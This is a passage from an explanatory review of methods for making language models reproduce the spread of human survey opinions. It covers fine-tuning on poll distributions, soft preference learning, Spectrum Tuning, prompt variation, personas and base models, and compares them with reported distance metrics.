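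For each question, the penalty is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the share of the group that chose an option and q is the model's probability for it. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, but with the human distribution first, so the penalty is large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. If people split 40/30/20/10 and the model gives 64/27/8/1, the penalty is 0.26. The largest term, 0.23, comes from giving 1 percent to an answer that 10 percent of people chose. The uniform baseline would get only 0.11. Training on this penalty therefore strongly pushes a collapsed model to spread its answers, and the penalty reaches zero only when the model matches the real shares.

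The training questions came from Pew polls. Suh and colleagues tested the models on OpinionQA questions from polls they had left out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance over 22 groups for the largest model, Llama 3 70B.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 0.178 | 0.208 |
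| Best prompt without training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Without training, the model covered about 27 percent of the distance from the uniform baseline to the human limit on both OpinionQA and the General Social Survey. Training raised this to 57 percent and 64 percent, respectively. Noise can't explain the gain, since a model that answered at random would do no better than the uniform baseline. Suh and colleagues also report gains for groups that weren't in the training data. However, both surveys cover the United States, and the subjects of long-running polls tend to recur.

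The penalty treats each question separately, which limits what the training can correct. The answers of 1,000 simulated people could have the right split on taxes and on guns, but individuals might still combine these views in unrealistic ways.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied much the same training to whole countries, using two international surveys of cultural values. Their method clearly beat the alternatives on new questions, new countries and a survey absent from training. But they acknowledge that even their best models struggle, especially on new questions, which a pollster would most want to simulate.

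### Learning how groups differ

Fine-tuned models should be compared with the survey data used to train them. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) gave models a small sample of real answers to a question and asked them to predict the full survey's results on the same question. Using the small sample itself as the prediction gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full results. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.119 to 0.139, depending on the model, so it was at best slightly more accurate than the sample and in one case less accurate.

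Their own method adds a second stage, which trains the model on the differences between groups. Suppose the sample contains hundreds of young women from cities but only 15 from the countryside. The method finds all pairs of groups that differ only in where people live, ranks the answers within each group, and measures how far the answer at each rank shifts from city to countryside. It then applies this shift to the model's prediction for young urban women. The result is a training target for young rural women that is less noisy than their 15 answers.

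This lowered the distance to between 0.103 and 0.113. Huang and colleagues estimate that a researcher would need 53 to 69 percent less real data for the same accuracy. The improvement over the sample is good evidence that the model does more than repeat its training data.

They also ran the harder test, without any real answers to the target questions, on the same division of the World Values Survey that Cao and colleagues had used. These are the Wasserstein distances for Qwen3-32B:

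| | New questions | New populations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Ordinary survey fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| With the second stage | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.069 |

Most of the gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning. The second stage cut the remaining error by 18 percent on new questions, but by only 5 to 7 percent for new populations.

The second stage assumes that each trait shifts opinion in the same way regardless of a person's other traits. If education moves Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions on some issue, the method will average the two shifts and could erase a real disagreement. The method guards well against random noise in small groups, but it may make those groups look too much like everyone else.

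### Training on psychology experiments

Centaur's developers fine-tuned Llama on a different kind of human data, a large collection of laboratory experiments called Psych-101. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur scored 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 1.21 for its base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of that base. They conclude that ordinary instruction tuning helps where people agree, while Centaur's training preserves the spread of answers where people disagree.

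The comparison with the ordinary tuned model may put Centaur at a disadvantage, because Centaur probably couldn't answer in percentages. Its gain of about seven points over the base model is easier to interpret, and suggests that training on human choices can improve a simulator on unfamiliar tasks. That gain is modest compared with what survey training achieved on surveys.

### A separate reward for variety

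Few developers will train an assistant mainly to match polls, so it would be useful if preference tuning itself did less damage. In the standard objective, the penalty for moving away from the starting model combines two quantities. The cross-entropy is large when the tuned model often gives replies that were improbable under the starting model. The entropy measures how varied the tuned model's replies are. A single number, b, weights both. Soft preference learning, the method proposed by Slocum and colleagues, gives the entropy its own weight, a, so that training maximizes

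average reward + a × entropy − b × cross-entropy

If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to P₀^(b/a) × p^(1/a), where P₀ is the answer's probability under the starting model. When a equals b, this reduces to the ordinary formula.

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the starting model gives both the same probability, and b is 0.1. Ordinary tuning (a = 0.1) gives A 98.3 percent. Doubling a lowers this to 88 percent, and a = 1 restores the raters' 60 percent exactly. Because b can stay small, the starting model's preference also matters less. If the starting model gave A 60 percent, the result at a = 1 would be 61 percent, compared with 69 percent under ordinary tuning with b = 1.

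The effect is similar to raising the temperature for whole replies instead of single tokens, so the best replies stay the most probable. Slocum and colleagues showed this with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. A model trained with DPO often named the doctor Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but filled some of them with broken words. A model trained with soft preference learning, in which a was twice b, also varied the stories and made far fewer such errors.

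In theory, the proportions are right only at a = 1, but the researchers found that quality begins to fall before that point, perhaps because the model then also reproduces careless ratings. They got the best results from a compromise value of a, at which the model still exaggerates majorities. The gains they report are in chat, difficult math problems and calibration on multiple-choice benchmarks. Even at a = 1, the proportions would be those of raters comparing an assistant's replies, not those of the public answering a poll.

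### Spectrum Tuning

A developer can also skip the assistant stage and teach a base model to follow a description while keeping the range of its outputs. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks with varied valid outputs, including one person's survey answers, poems of a certain form and random draws from a distribution. Each training example is a description followed by many outputs from the same source, in random order. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction but computes the loss only on the outputs.

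For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by giving each output that fits the right probability. For later outputs, it does better by also using the earlier ones, for example by inferring a respondent's politics from previous answers. A fifth of cases omit the description, so the model has to rely on the earlier outputs alone.

They trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B and compared them with the developers' base and tuned versions. The first row of the table gives the models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions in seven new datasets, where 0 means the distributions are identical. The other rows give the number of different valid outputs the models produced in 100 attempts at a separate set of tasks.

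| | Base | Ordinary tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid outputs, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different valid outputs, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Ordinary tuned models were further from the targets than base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on draws from an urn, although the paper says the pattern held on every task. Spectrum Tuning improved on the base model in ten comparisons, matched it in ten and did worse in one. The test used the probabilities each model gave to the options as its answer, so the results concern sampling and not the ability to state a distribution.

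The restored spread proved useful for predicting real people's answers to World Values Survey questions from some of their other answers. Gemma's most probable answer was right 42.6 percent of the time with Spectrum Tuning, 42.1 percent for the base model and 40.4 percent for the ordinary tuned model. But judging from the average penalties, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the person's actual answer was 26, 22 and less than 2 percent respectively. The ordinary tuned model was right almost as often as the others, but when it was wrong, it had given the alternatives far too little probability.

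Spectrum Tuning also produced well-calibrated probabilities. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 22.3 for the ordinary tuned model. Adding random noise could fix overconfidence, but it would not also raise the probability of the right answer above the base model's. The results depend on the choice of data, not just the format. When Sorensen and colleagues used the same format to train models on tasks with a single correct answer, the average divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equal amount of their varied data.

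Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are less capable assistants than ordinary tuned models. They scored lower on general benchmarks, about the same as their base versions, and often ignored instructions such as "In five words". This seems a minor drawback for silicon sampling. The largest model tested has only 14 billion parameters, though, so it isn't clear how well the method works on much larger ones.

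### Varying the prompt

Researchers who can't retrain a model can only change its input. If they want only the overall result of a poll, asking a tuned model for percentages usually works better, but simulations of interacting people need an answer from each person. For these simulations, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt between respondents. Each call uses one of four orders of the options, one of three wordings of the question and one of three positions for the persona, which gives 36 versions of the prompt without increasing the number of calls.

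On 100 OpinionQA questions, this reduced GPT-4o's total variation distance by 21 percent, from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spaces and punctuation had no such effect.

Jang and colleagues recognize that almost any added spread would help a collapsed model, and they offer three pieces of evidence that the spread they add is more than noise. Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed significantly on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. The correlation between the simulated and real party gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the gap had the right direction on 76 percent of questions, up from 64 percent. In two open models, the pooled answers also moved closer to the distribution each model gave when asked for percentages, and ended up closer to that distribution than to the uniform baseline.

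These results suggest that some of the added variation reflects real opinion, but they are modest, and with 50 questions the rise in correlation could easily be chance. The third comparison is the least convincing, because spreading near-certain answers more evenly would usually also bring them closer to the stated distribution. A stricter test would mix random answers into the original output until it had the same entropy, then compare the errors. The difference might be small, judging by Jang and colleagues' figures. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added much less entropy than varying the prompt, but it reduced the error by nearly as much per unit of entropy.

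Shuffling the options may also add noise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that models tend to pick certain letters and positions, so a new order can change a persona's answer even if the content of the options had no effect on it. A real person who supports a law usually still supports it when the options are reversed. The method may therefore improve the totals by making each simulated respondent unreliable, which is a problem because the method is meant for simulating individuals.

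### Does a more detailed persona help?

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compared several popular ways of getting more varied opinions from seven chat models. Yao used 100 open-ended questions from real users and five levels of persona detail, from no persona to a biography of about 150 words. Another language model split each reply into separate opinions, and Yao measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings.

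A single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced most of the gain. Adding name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and for three of the models it reduced diversity. The full biography recovered a little diversity. The reduction agrees with Bhattacharyya and colleagues' finding that extra attributes can bring personas closer together.

Adding personas widened the range of opinion more than describing each one in more detail. When Yao divided 20 personas into groups of five, 59 to 82 percent of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. The figure was about 30 percent for two random halves of the answers generated without personas. Interviewing each persona over several turns produced largely different opinions from putting five of them in a discussion, so using both methods gave a wider range than either alone. Instructing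 the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, and the same was true of raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, though that is a small increase.

Yao says that these measures show which viewpoints appear, not how common they are, and that they could reward implausible opinions. A simulated population in which every view appears equally often would score very well on them but make an inaccurate poll. The study is useful for collecting possible objections to a policy, but it doesn't show which method gives the right proportions for a poll.

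### Interviews with real people

A real interview could give a persona details that a model wouldn't invent. Park and colleagues used such interviews in their 2024 simulations of 1,000 people. Moon and colleagues consider the approach promising, but note that interviews are expensive and that sharing the life stories of living people raises privacy problems.

Each simulated respondent then has a real counterpart, so researchers can compare the two sets of answers one by one. A fair score is normalized, meaning that the simulation's accuracy is divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, because a simulation can't be expected to predict someone better than that person's earlier answers do. If participants give the same answer 80 percent of the time when asked again, and the simulated respondents match them 60 percent of the time, the normalized accuracy is 75 percent.

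A high normalized score doesn't show that the spread of answers is right, because agents can raise their individual accuracy by giving the typical answer whenever the interview doesn't make a person's view clear. Researchers therefore also need to compare the pooled distributions of answers.

### The limits of base models

Base models keep more of the range of opinion, but developers generally withhold the most capable ones. Moon and colleagues point out that preserving a base model is technically simple, since a developer only has to save a copy before tuning starts. Sorensen and colleagues ask whether companies could instead offer models that are easy to steer and match real distributions while keeping their safety constraints. Until companies do, anyone simulating opinion has to choose between a weaker base model and a stronger tuned one.

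Base models are also harder to direct. In tests by Sorensen and colleagues, base models given only a description of a task produced valid output less than 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 70 percent for tuned models. On questions with a fixed set of answers, the base models put only about half of their probability on the valid options. Examples in the prompt help a great deal, but they can also influence the answers. Moon and colleagues add that the sampling settings need careful adjustment, or the life stories become inconsistent. Researchers therefore have more choices to make, and when the poll is new, they have no answers from real people to guide them.

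Models called "base models" are also less likely to be free of instruction data than they once were. Olmo 3's late pretraining, for example, included such data. Even a model without such a stage will have learned something about how assistants talk, because text from the internet now contains many chatbot conversations.

Base models trained on some instruction data can still be useful respondents. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, which had such data in its pretraining, had the lowest emulation error in Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison. Some assistant-style text in pretraining therefore seems to do much less harm than full tuning, though it may still do some. Simulating the same poll with Olmo 3 from before and after the late stage of pretraining that adds this text would show how much.
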